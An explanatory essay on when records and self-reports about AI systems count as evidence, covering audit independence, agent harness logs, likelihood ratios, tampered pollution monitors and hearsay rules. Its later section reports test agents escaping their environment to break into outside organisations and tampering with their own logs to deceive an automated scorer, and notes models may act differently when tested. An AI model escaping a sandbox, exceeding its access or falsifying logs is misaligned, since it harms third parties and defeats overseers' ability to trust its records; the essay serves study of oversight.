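# Audits and self-reports of AI systems: what makes a record evidence when the measured party can influence it

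## Claims, records and who writes them

An AI audit is a check on a claim about an artificial intelligence system, carried out by someone other than the party whose system it is. A self-report is an account that this party could influence. The difference matters because people who buy, regulate or insure AI systems seldom watch them at work and instead rely on records, such as test scores, tallies of how often a system's forecasts came true, and logs of actions taken by an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools). A record is any stored result that someone offers as evidence about a system. Its writer is the person or program that produced it, which may not be the one that later stores, signs or publishes it. The measured party is the subject of the measurement and has a stake in the result.

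The practice of having outsiders check an organization's account of itself comes from finance. Managers prepare a company's financial statements, and outside accountants examine them with access to books the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) dates the modern practice to the nineteenth century, when investors were sending capital across borders, notably to finance American railroads. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 raised expectations of auditors' independence.

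The word "audit" came to AI from more than one field. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, traces many narrow tests of AI systems to field experiments on housing discrimination, in which researchers checked whether landlords treated applicants differently by race or another protected trait. New York City's Local Law 144 requires one such measurement for automated hiring tools, an independent calculation of each group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, uses the accounting sense, in which an audit can validate a claim. Brundage and colleagues apply that sense to whole companies. All these senses are still in use, so an "AI audit" may be a single bias statistic or a long investigation of a developer.

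### One score and five decisions

Suppose the claim "our model passed the safety evaluation" rests on 97 refusals out of 100 dangerous requests. Different parties may have chosen the requests and the pass mark, supplied a version of the model, run the test, graded the answers, and decided to publish. What an outsider can conclude from the same score of 97 depends a good deal on who did each of these things.

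| Decision | Self-report | Commissioned test | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks and pass mark | Company | Company and outside firm, by contract | Auditor, before any result exists |
| Supplying the model version | Company | Company | Company; auditor confirms that it matches the deployed version |
| Running the test | Company | Outside firm | Auditor |
| Grading the answers | Company | Outside firm | Auditor |
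| Deciding to publish | Company | Company | Auditor, or a rule that both sides fixed beforehand |

A reader can fill in such a table only if the publisher provides the details. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that published evaluations state, among other things, the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access, time, computing power and money they had.

Much outside testing of advanced AI falls in the middle column. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that drew on non-public information. The column covers quite different arrangements. Bogen compares two reviews of hiring software. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and made the resulting report available only under a legal agreement. The report did not disclose how far HireVue had influenced the wording of the findings.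 Pymetrics worked with academic researchers, who published the contract and the protocol and received the money as a university grant before delivering results. A clause barred Pymetrics from editing their findings. Other scholars still criticised the Pymetrics arrangement for conflicts of interest.

OpenAI's programme of November 2026 is a more recent mixed case. Four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) agreed to assess its models and safeguards, some of them from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI supplies saved model versions, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. That is far more than the public sees. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information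 from Apollo on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, and it approves in advance the models, documents and researchers that Transluce can reach. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replied that no standards for such embedded work exist yet, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So outsiders do the analysis, but OpenAI partly controls what they can analyse. Their findings may be sound for the material they saw, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the rest.

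The right-hand column corresponds to a strict definition, in which an audit is a check of a stated claim against criteria fixed beforehand, by someone other than the measured party, using evidence that party does not control. Brundage and colleagues define an audit more loosely, as a systematic examination by "a qualified party", and use separate assurance levels to express how much the auditor took on trust. Under their definition, an outsider who relies heavily on the company's own documents can still perform an audit, though a weaker one, whereas the strict definition treats those documents as self-reports even after an outsider has reviewed them.

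### Capacity, not conduct

A self-report is a record whose content the measured party could have determined, whether or not it did. The definition is based on capacity because a reader can often find out who had access to a grader or a log file. It is much harder to find out whether anyone misused that access, and harder still to find out their motives.

A self-report can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. A harness is the software that runs an agent, calls tools for the model and usually writes the log. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn (a tool call is a model's request to take an action, such as running a command or editing a file). When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved a record that contained neither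 the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Every line in those records was true, and no reader could have noticed the gap from them alone. Dai and colleagues noticed it because their test environment kept its own ledger of the messages. The test environment was a second writer, meaning a party or program outside the measured party's control that keeps its own record of the same events.

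A record can be a self-report even if the measured party did not influence the result. A company that wrote its own test, ran it once and published whatever came out has produced a self-report, which may well be accurate, so the term does not imply misconduct. NTIA points out that developers have better access to the relevant material than outsiders do, that internal evaluation is the more mature practice, and that independent evaluations will often start from it. But Bogen warns that organisations may choose in advance the methods most likely to make them look good, or report the good results and leave out the bad. Readers cannot tell from a published score alone whether a company has done this.

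Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, suggest a usable limit on what counts as the capacity to influence a record. They ask whether the party under audit, or its provider or host, could have altered the evidence without detection. Without some limit, every record could be called a self-report, because a company with enough money and nerve could bribe any auditor or break into any server. Within the limit, capacity is still a matter of degree. A developer that also wrote the grader had a more direct way to shape the score than one that only supplied the model version.

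### Company, harness and model

The measured party can be the company, the harness or the model. The company is the developer or the firm that operates an agent, and its stake is commercial. The harness is a program with no interests of its own, but its operator has interests, and when people use the harness's log to judge how an agent ran, that log should also show the harness's own faults. The model is a measured party whenever its statements about its own work serve as evidence. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) examines language models that propose changes inside an evolutionary search (a procedure that keeps the best of many candidate solutions) and report on their own proposals. The paper separates three possible failures: the report can be numerically inaccurate, the stated reasons can have no effect on what follows, and selection for good solutions can take no account of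 the quality of the reports.

A record can be independent of one of these and wholly dependent on another. If an outside laboratory runs an agent on its own computers and relies on the harness's log, the company cannot alter that log, but the harness wrote all of it. This dependence on the harness is normal. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. (A language model made these judgements from the source code; a model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen and gave partial credit on the last.) In other cases, the record is independent of the agent but not of the firm using it. When a firm's mail server logs every message its agent sends, the agent cannot alter the log, but the firm's IT department can. The log is therefore excellent evidence for a manager worried about a faulty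 agent, but a customer who suspects the firm still has only the firm's own account.

The model's influence is the hardest of the three to remove. Even if an auditor controls the tasks, the machines and the grading, the model still produces the behaviour under test, and it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades is the audit's overall grade. An auditor with a strong mandate from a regulator still scores 0 if they use the company's own model to check logs that the audited agent wrote about itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander support the rule with argument and a mathematical model and have not tried it on real audits, but it shows why a report that calls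 an auditor independent needs to say of whom.

### Audits and their neighbours

How close an internal audit comes to a real audit depends on who is relying on it. Many firms divide risk management into three "lines of defence": the product's developers manage its risks, a risk or compliance team sets the framework, and an in-house audit team reviews how well both are working. The audit team can see nearly everything, which few outsiders can. For a board that wants to know whether a product group followed the rules, the team's review may come close to a real audit, because the product group is the measured party. For the public, the measured party is the whole company, so the same review is a self-report. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of who controls the auditor, a second team in the same reporting line gets a 1, a separate firm that the company pays gets a 2, and only an auditor appointed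 by a third party and paid by someone other than the company gets a 3.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to make it misbehave. Bogen distinguishes two aims that people conflate. A search for unforeseen harms needs many kinds of testers who are free to explore, and it doesn't check a claim because nobody has made one yet. A test of a particular safeguard follows definitions and protocols, and it can give an auditor evidence if the threshold was set beforehand.

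A model card or system card is the developer's own description of a system's properties and risks. Brundage and colleagues compare it to a financial statement, which makes it the document an auditor would check. Developers often mention outside testers in these cards, frequently with little detail about the testers' methods, but mentioning them does not make the card an audit.

A benchmark score is a result on a fixed set of tasks, and on its own it could belong in any column of the table above. Researchers commonly sort scores by who reported them. Of 248 sources that appeared after a model's release, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counts 211 as fully third-party, 17 as fully first-party, and 20 as both, because a model provider had reported results for its own model and for other providers' models. This sorting leaves out the reporter's interest in the result. A provider in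 the last group counts as a third party when it tests a rival's model, even though it has a stake in how that model scores.

### Claims that a record can settle

Even a perfectly placed auditor cannot check the claim "our agent is safe". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts accountants' preconditions for accepting an engagement. It calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version; the actions and period covered; the records that would settle the claim, which must be obtainable and have named writers; and the rule for deciding.

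In Zhao's example, a firm says of its document agent that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is narrower: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a signed-in person to first approve a permission naming the recipient and the exact file. Three records bear on this claim, each written by a different system: the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway's delivery log. The narrower claim doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch at once.

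A check can then return three verdicts. The records contradict the claim if they show that an action within its scope broke the policy. They support it if there is evidence that they captured every such action, and each one conforms. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. In Zhao's invented teaching case, the agent's chat interface logged a user's confirmation for an email to a press address, and the gateway logged the delivery, but the permission server held no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for all of March. The verdict on a second email is undecidable because the server's log for that hour, which could have shown whether a permission existed, was lost when the firm moved its storage. The verdict is also undecidable for a delivery that appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's signed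 log, because a person may also have used the sending account.

One well-documented exception is enough to contradict a claim about every email. Supporting the claim requires evidence that no email is missing from the records, and Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that the agent's own records can never provide that evidence.

Scores need the same treatment, and they also need a baseline. One of Zhao's illustrations uses the team's own benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations, in which detectors look for agents with more access than their task requires. The measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. A detector built from five security rules scored 0.654 over the whole set, while a trivial rule that flags every configuration scored 0.601. Across the six data sources, the detector's score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. The statement "Our detector scored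 0.65" would be true, but a buyer could not tell from it how close the trivial rule came or how much the score varied by source.

The claim "Our model passed the safety evaluation" could be made specific enough for an auditor to check: "In a March run, this version of the model, with the safeguards that customers get, refused at least 95 of the 100 requests in this version of the test at the first attempt. Crashes counted as failures. The laboratory that ran the test holds the transcripts, and two people not employed by the developer graded them." If only the developer holds the transcripts, the claim can be just as precise, but the auditor can check it only against the developer's copy.

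## What a record controlled by the measured party can prove

A developer's claim that its model refused at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests is precise, but it may rest on transcripts that only the developer holds. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would probably have been different if the claim were false. A party that controls a record can make it look the same either way, so a favourable record under its control supports the claim weakly, or not at all.

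The first premise, familiar from the philosophy of science, is what *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) calls the severity requirement. Data that agree with a hypothesis support it only if the hypothesis would, with high probability, have done worse on the test had it been false. A silent smoke alarm is good evidence that nothing is burning, but not if someone has taken out the battery.

The second premise is about what a party could do, so it applies to honest and dishonest parties alike. But how much weight a record loses depends on how likely the party is to use its control over the record.

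### A favourable result in numbers

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) uses a form of Bayes' theorem in which the odds on a claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio. (Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.) A ratio of 1 therefore leaves the odds unchanged. The encyclopedia uses the example of Sally Clark, whom a British court convicted of murdering her two infant sons before an appeal reversed the verdict. Both boys would have died whether she killed them or natural causes did, so the deaths alone could not favour either explanation.

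Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system complies with a safety requirement, which is odds of 1 to 1. Compliant systems pass a certain test 95% of the time, and non-compliant ones pass it 10% of the time. A pass is 9.5 times as likely if the system complies, so it raises the buyer's odds to 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

Now let the measured party turn a share *m* of failures into passes. A compliant system shows a pass in the 95% of cases where it really passed, plus a share *m* of the other 5%. A non-compliant system shows one in 10% of cases, plus a share *m* of the other 90%. The likelihood ratio of a pass becomes

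(0.95 + 0.05*m*) ÷ (0.10 + 0.90*m*)

| Share of failures turned into passes (*m*) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

*m* can be substantial even without forgery. If a developer may run the test five times and publish one pass, a non-compliant system will yield a publishable pass about 41% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. The ratio then drops from 9.5 to about 2.4.

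A better test does little to fix this. A non-compliant system shows a pass at least a share *m* of the time, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*m* with any test. When *m* is 0.2, the limit is 5. If the buyer switches to a much harder test that only 1% of non-compliant systems pass, the ratio rises from 9.5 to 95 when nobody can alter the results, but only from 3.4 to 4.6 when *m* is 0.2.

Adding results from the same source does not raise the limit on what a record can prove if a party willing to change one result would change them all. Similarly, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that when one AI agent confirms another that shares its components, an auditor still has only one opinion.

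Readers seldom know *m*, but they can estimate it. Someone who thinks it equally likely that a developer leaves its results alone and that it turns 40% of its failures into passes should treat a pass as if *m* were 0.2. This assumes that interference is equally likely whether or not the system complies. If developers of non-compliant systems interfere more, a pass is weaker evidence. The estimate has to come from information outside the record, such as what the party stands to gain and who might catch it interfering.

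The buyer's prior matters too. If it is 0.1, an untouched pass raises belief in compliance only to about 0.51, and a pass with *m* at 0.2 only to about 0.28. If 10% of non-compliant systems pass, it does not follow that a system that passes is 90% likely to comply. The encyclopedia calls this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy and illustrates it with a blood match that 5% of unrelated people would share. If the suspect had a 1% chance of being the source before the match, the match raises that to about 17%, not 95%.

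Mayo distrusts likelihood ratios as a measure of evidence because they compare the probability of the data under two hypotheses without accounting for how anyone selected the data or the hypothesis. A finding picked from many attempts can then count as much as one from a plan fixed in advance. For a reader of a self-report, much of this difficulty goes away if the reader treats the developer's report of a pass as the data and asks how probable that report was under each hypothesis, reruns included. In the example of five runs, the ratio is 9.5 for a single run but 2.4 for the published pass. A reader who applies 9.5 to the published pass makes the error that worries Mayo, and can correct it only by knowing, or at least suspecting, that there were reruns.

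### A verdict that may never be wrong

An auditor who has to sign a verdict may not want it to depend on a guess about *m*. Zhao gives a version of the argument without probabilities. In this model, the audited party is an agent and the team that runs it. The audited party writes its own records and may leave out actions, but it never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those entries.

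A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A decision rule is "sound" if, in every world that fits the model, it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The same-records lemma concerns two worlds that leave identical records, where the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. Its verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

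The coverage corollary applies the lemma to self-written records. Suppose that, in every world, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records that the rule reads. Then a sound rule can never return "supported". To see why, suppose it did in some world. If the claim is false there, the verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could have committed one more violation and the audited party could have left it out of its own log. Every record would be the same but the claim would be false, so the lemma rules out the verdict.

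In Zhao's illustration, the agent's log lists two actions, both with valid permission. The agent may have done nothing else, or it may also have taken a third action without permission and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the log cannot tell which happened, because the log would be the same in both cases.

The corollary also covers some records that the party doesn't write. A gateway's log can't support claims about an action that can bypass the gateway, so an operator who offers the log as proof has to show that the gateway can't be bypassed. Even then, Zhao claims only that coverage is necessary for support, not that it is sufficient.

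A sound rule must never be wrong, so the verdict is "undecidable" if the claim would be false in even one possible world that fits the record, however improbable that world is. A reader who weighs probabilities can still learn from such a record. When Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered agent records with a ledger kept outside the harness, they found 33 that would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A record from one of the other harnesses they tested is therefore probably not misleading, but the evidence for this comes from the outside ledger, not from the record itself.

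### One exception against full coverage

Refuting a claim takes much less than proving it. Suppose a policy requires permission for every action, the records show an action within its scope, and a complete log of permissions contains none that covers it. Zhao proves that "contradicted" is then correct in every world with those records, whatever else the party left out, because the action took place without permission in all of them.

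Mayo illustrates a similar imbalance with swans. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it is almost no evidence that 90% of swans are white, because it fits nearly every other percentage as well. "Every email had permission" is also a claim about all cases. An auditor can refute it by finding one email sent without permission, but can support it only by ruling out every such email that might be hidden.

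One authenticated counterexample refutes a claim about every action, but only a complete record could prove it. The reverse is true of a claim that something happened at least once, such as "this agent has found a real security flaw", which one authenticated case proves and only a complete record could refute.

A record controlled by the developer can support or refute a claim about a score, but it may not reveal earlier runs. If a developer claims that a model refused at least 95 of 100 requests, 95 authenticated refusals would support the claim and six authenticated failures would refute it. The auditor can tell if a transcript is missing, because the number of requests is known. But if the developer also claims that the model refused at the first attempt, the auditor has to rule out an earlier run. The developer could have deleted one and still have all 100 transcripts from the later run.

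### Records that contain inventions

Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions from the record but never invents them. The assumption covers only actions, so Zhao's model allows the party to log an approval that no person gave.

An experiment by Dai and colleagues shows that the software does not guarantee even this much. They altered aider, a harness for programming agents, to write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own checksums flagged none of the 28 records. Because the researchers introduced these faults deliberately, the experiment does not measure how often harnesses invent text in ordinary use. The fault they describe in unmodified SWE-agent is an omission.

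If the audited party can invent entries, the coverage corollary still holds, because more histories fit the same records and support becomes even harder to justify. The result about refutation is less secure, because an entry showing a violation no longer proves that the violation took place if the audited party wrote it. The auditor also needs an independent record of the action. The audited party could have a reason to invent evidence against itself, since in Zhao's model it includes both an agent and the people who run it, and a firm in trouble might well prefer a log in which its agent is to blame. A bug in the harness could also create a false entry by accident.

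### China's pollution monitors

None of this shows that parties who control their own records use that control. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from air pollution readings in China, where local officials had reason to want low readings and the central government changed who produced them.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what happened when air pollution monitoring became automatic. They used news reports to find the exact date of the switch in each of 123 cities, which had 654 monitoring stations in total, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). They then compared the reported concentration of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after that date. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design,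 assumes that the air itself does not change suddenly on the day an office changes its equipment, so a jump in the figures on that day points to the reporting.

Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after automation, and the rise lasted. It averaged 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre across cities, roughly 30% of the mean level after automation. The cities did not all switch on the same day, so a single nationwide change in the air is unlikely to explain the rise.

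The design does not rule out that the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones. The variation between cities is somewhat at odds with that explanation, since a change of instrument should have about the same effect everywhere. The estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities, and in 33 of them the rise was statistically significant on its own. So manipulation seems to have been widespread but not universal.

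Some cities had probably reported honestly, but every city could distort its numbers, and people reading the old figures could not tell which cities had done so. Residents still seem to have relied on those figures. After automation, online searches for face masks and air filters, which strongly predict purchases, went up.

The study shows that the problem can be large when officials are accountable for the numbers they report, and that taking control of the record away from them can reveal it. It gives no value of *m* for AI developers, whose incentives and chances of being caught differ from those of the officials.

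### When the independent writer is wrong

Zhao also assumes that the independent writer is accurate. The automatic stations in China were independent writers, but some local officials soon found a way to make them inaccurate.

Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that four government employees in the city of Xi'an tampered with monitoring equipment 28 times in February and early March 2016 by stuffing cotton into the sampling devices. The environment ministry in Beijing directly controlled the stations, but the officials did not need to alter any entries because the monitors were recording air that had passed through the cotton.

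Ministry staff noticed because they could compare stations. At one o'clock on 24 February, a site in the Yanliang district recorded about 15 micrograms per cubic metre of PM2.5, a finer kind of particle, while other sites in the district recorded more than four times as much.

The comparison did not always work so fast. Zou (2018), in *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*, reports that people in Linfen, Shanxi province, tampered with monitors at six stations more than 100 times in the year starting April 2017. The national monitoring centre did not alert the ministry to abnormal data until March 2018, and a court later sentenced 16 people.

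The coverage corollary still holds if the second writer is inaccurate, because that inaccuracy doesn't make self-written records any better as evidence. But it does undermine an auditor's verdicts that rely on the second writer, since a faulty gateway could hide a violation or appear to show one. Zhao's argument therefore establishes more about the limits of self-written records than about what independent records can do.

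The cotton also shows that a party can influence a result without altering the record, by changing what goes into it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez‐Richet and Skreta, 2022) models this problem with an applicant who wants approval and can secretly falsify its true state at a cost, and an examiner who wants to approve only applicants that meet a standard. The examiner's best test sets the passing threshold above that standard. It also approves some non-compliant applicants, so that they have less reason to falsify. Some compliant applicants also falsify to reach the higher threshold, and the examiner's design depends on their doing so.

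A test whose results can be falsified can still be informative if falsifying them is difficult and the examiner designs the test with that risk in mind. Someone who only reads a developer's published score is in a weaker position, because the passing standard is already set and cheating may take almost no effort.

### Whether the argument is ad hominem

Most records are closer to testimony than to proofs, because the audience has to take the speaker's word for what happened. Courts openly assess the speaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains, whether a witness proves that the accused was near the crime depends on how truthful and reliable the fact-finder judges that witness to be. Developers may reply that this attacks the source and ignores the evidence. Rejecting a proof because a disreputable person wrote it is a fallacy, since anyone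 can check the steps, but most records can't be checked that way.

The argument also stops short of what an ad hominem attack would conclude. It never gives a reason to think that a claim is false. In the formula above, the ratio for a pass falls towards 1 as control increases but does not go below it, so a favourable self-report can fail to help a developer without counting against it. (An unfavourable one is a different matter, because a party has little reason to fake it.)

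Who reported a result matters much less when outsiders can repeat the work. Zhao published a detector score of 0.654 on a benchmark by the same research group, so the score is a self-report. But the group has released the code with the version of every software dependency fixed, and the scoring runs in about a second, so a sceptic can recompute the score without trusting the group's report. A rerun can confirm only the calculation, not whether the benchmark's labels are right.

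The complaint is still partly right, because readers who can't tell an honest developer from a dishonest one will discount both developers' results equally when each has full control over them. With *m* estimated at 0.8, the honest developer's genuine pass has a ratio of 1.2, whereas an uncontrolled pass would have a ratio of 9.5. This is unfair to the developer, though the reader has done nothing wrong. The developer can recover the difference only by giving up some control.

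### The party that knows most

The other reply is that auditors shouldn't discount records from the people who built a system or the software that ran it, because they are the best sources of information about it. The premise is true, and measurements by Dai and colleagues support it. They asked language models to identify the fault each agent had been dealing with in a set of runs. With the harness's own record (and the failing test and code changes that came with it), the three models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. With only the final code, none managed more than 17%. An auditor who discarded the record would lose most of that accuracy.

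But the same readers were poor at telling whether a record was true. The researchers altered one place in each of 115 records, screening the changes so that a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. One examiner flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones, so a clean record was only about 1.9 times as likely as an altered one to pass (95% against 51%). This likelihood ratio was about 1.4 for panels of human readers, who flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. Another examiner reached about 3.9, but it also flagged 42% of the clean records.

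The examiners also overrated their own evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and mark which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words. All three marked too many, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

A developer that knows its system well can write a harder test, which non-compliant systems seldom pass, but the likelihood ratio still cannot exceed 1/*m* because the developer controls the record. The same limit applies to an internal team that works only from material the audited side could have changed. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal audit that does everything such audits normally do but relies on the audited side's own family of models and the provider's logs finds nothing in the worst case. They derive this from a condition the model places on evidence, not from observed audits, so it shows a limit, not how internal audits usually go.

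An auditor can use the developer's knowledge without accepting its measurements. Engineers who know where a system tends to fail can say which tasks to try and which hours of a log to examine. The auditor can then run those tasks independently or compare those hours with a record someone else kept. The developer might still steer the auditor away from the worst failures, so the auditor also needs to pick some tasks and hours without its advice.

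## Self-reports that do count as evidence

A developer's control over its own test results weakens its passes far more than its failures. In the example of the safety test, non-compliant systems fail 90% of the time and compliant ones 5% of the time, so a failure is 18 times as likely if the system does not comply. Suppose developers of both kinds of system hide the same share *m* of their failures. The likelihood ratio of a reported failure is then

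0.90(1 − *m*) ÷ 0.05(1 − *m*) = 18

for any *m* below 1. With *m* at 0.8, only 18% of non-compliant systems and 1% of compliant ones show a failure, so hiding makes reported failures rarer, but each one counts for as much as before. A buyer who started at 50% should now put the chance of compliance at about 5%.

Other kinds of interference do lower the ratio. If developers of non-compliant systems hide 80% of their failures and developers of compliant ones hide only 20%, it drops to 4.5. Invented failures also lower it. If developers report every real failure but also report 5% of their passes as failures, the ratio is about 9.3. Few developers would do that with a safety test, but an admission can sometimes help the party making it as well as harm it.

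### Admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and on 20 July found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on 21 July.

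Few companies would falsely claim to have attacked a partner, so OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would admit to an attack nobody had noticed, because Hugging Face had already disclosed this one and was reconstructing it from its own systems, which made silence risky. OpenAI's later admissions are better evidence of its candour, because outsiders could hardly have discovered what they revealed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical report of 26 August disclosed a failure to act on several warning signs before the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also concedes that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

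Anthropic could more easily have stayed quiet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic was still under some pressure to disclose them, because it began the review after OpenAI's disclosure, when a later leak would have looked worse.

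Anthropic's admission of three intrusions is evidence that at least three occurred, but not that only three did. In September, it reported a fourth, from January 2026, although its July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

An admission may also serve another interest, such as marketing. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed the seriousness of the matter. The announcement described the incident as "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to the models. Some people called the whole attack a stunt. Platformer rejects this because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days, and law enforcement became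 involved. Hugging Face's own records of detecting the attack are better evidence still, because OpenAI did not write them. The intrusion is therefore well established, but OpenAI's description of its models as state of the art is a favourable self-report, and readers should discount it as they would any other.

### Hearsay and its exceptions

Courts have long had to separate the damaging parts of a statement from the convenient ones. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The US Federal Rules of Evidence exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) makes an exception for statements against interest. The speaker must be unavailable to testify, and the statement must be so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only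 if they believed it. A party's own statements are easier to use against it, because Rule 801(d)(2) does not count them as hearsay. Someone suing OpenAI could therefore offer its July admission without having to show that it was damaging.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had caught a man with cocaine in his car. He admitted knowing about it but said it belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the exception for statements against interest covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, because mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie.

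Readers can divide Anthropic's July post in the same way. Admitting the intrusions hurts the company. It benefits from its opinion that they were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and from its remark that its newest model stopped on realising that the target was real. Both statements may be correct, but the admission is not evidence for either. Anthropic also warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

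Rule 803(6) makes another exception, for routine business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have supplied the information at or near the time it happened, and the business must keep such records as a regular practice. The opponent can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. The exception rests on the idea that a firm needs accurate records to run, and that a clerk making an entry seldom knows a lawsuit will depend on it.

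*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) shows a limit to that reasoning. After an accident at a railway crossing, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railroad official, but he died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement in its own defence as a record made in the regular course of business. The Supreme Court ruled it inadmissible because, even if a company routinely collected statements after accidents, their main use would still be "in litigating, not in railroading".

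By this reasoning, the transcripts that Anthropic saved during its tests are better evidence than the post it wrote after finding the intrusions. But a routine record can still be faulty. SWE-agent's logs were routine, yet they left out some of the model's tool calls. And a log is no longer routine in the relevant sense if the agent expects someone to grade it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack told Forlini that agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions to deceive the benchmark's automated scorer.

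These rules decide what a jury may hear, and the jury then decides how much of it to believe. They also fit AI systems badly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks hearsay law probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply when a party presents AI output through a witness who only "pressed the button".

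The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes an objection that it could cover geolocation data and surveillance footage. The revised draft of May 2026 covers only AI. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. A draft note suggests that judges consider which records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it.

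None of this is law. The committee chose not to publish the revised draft for comment, and any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). In October, experts advising the committee struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

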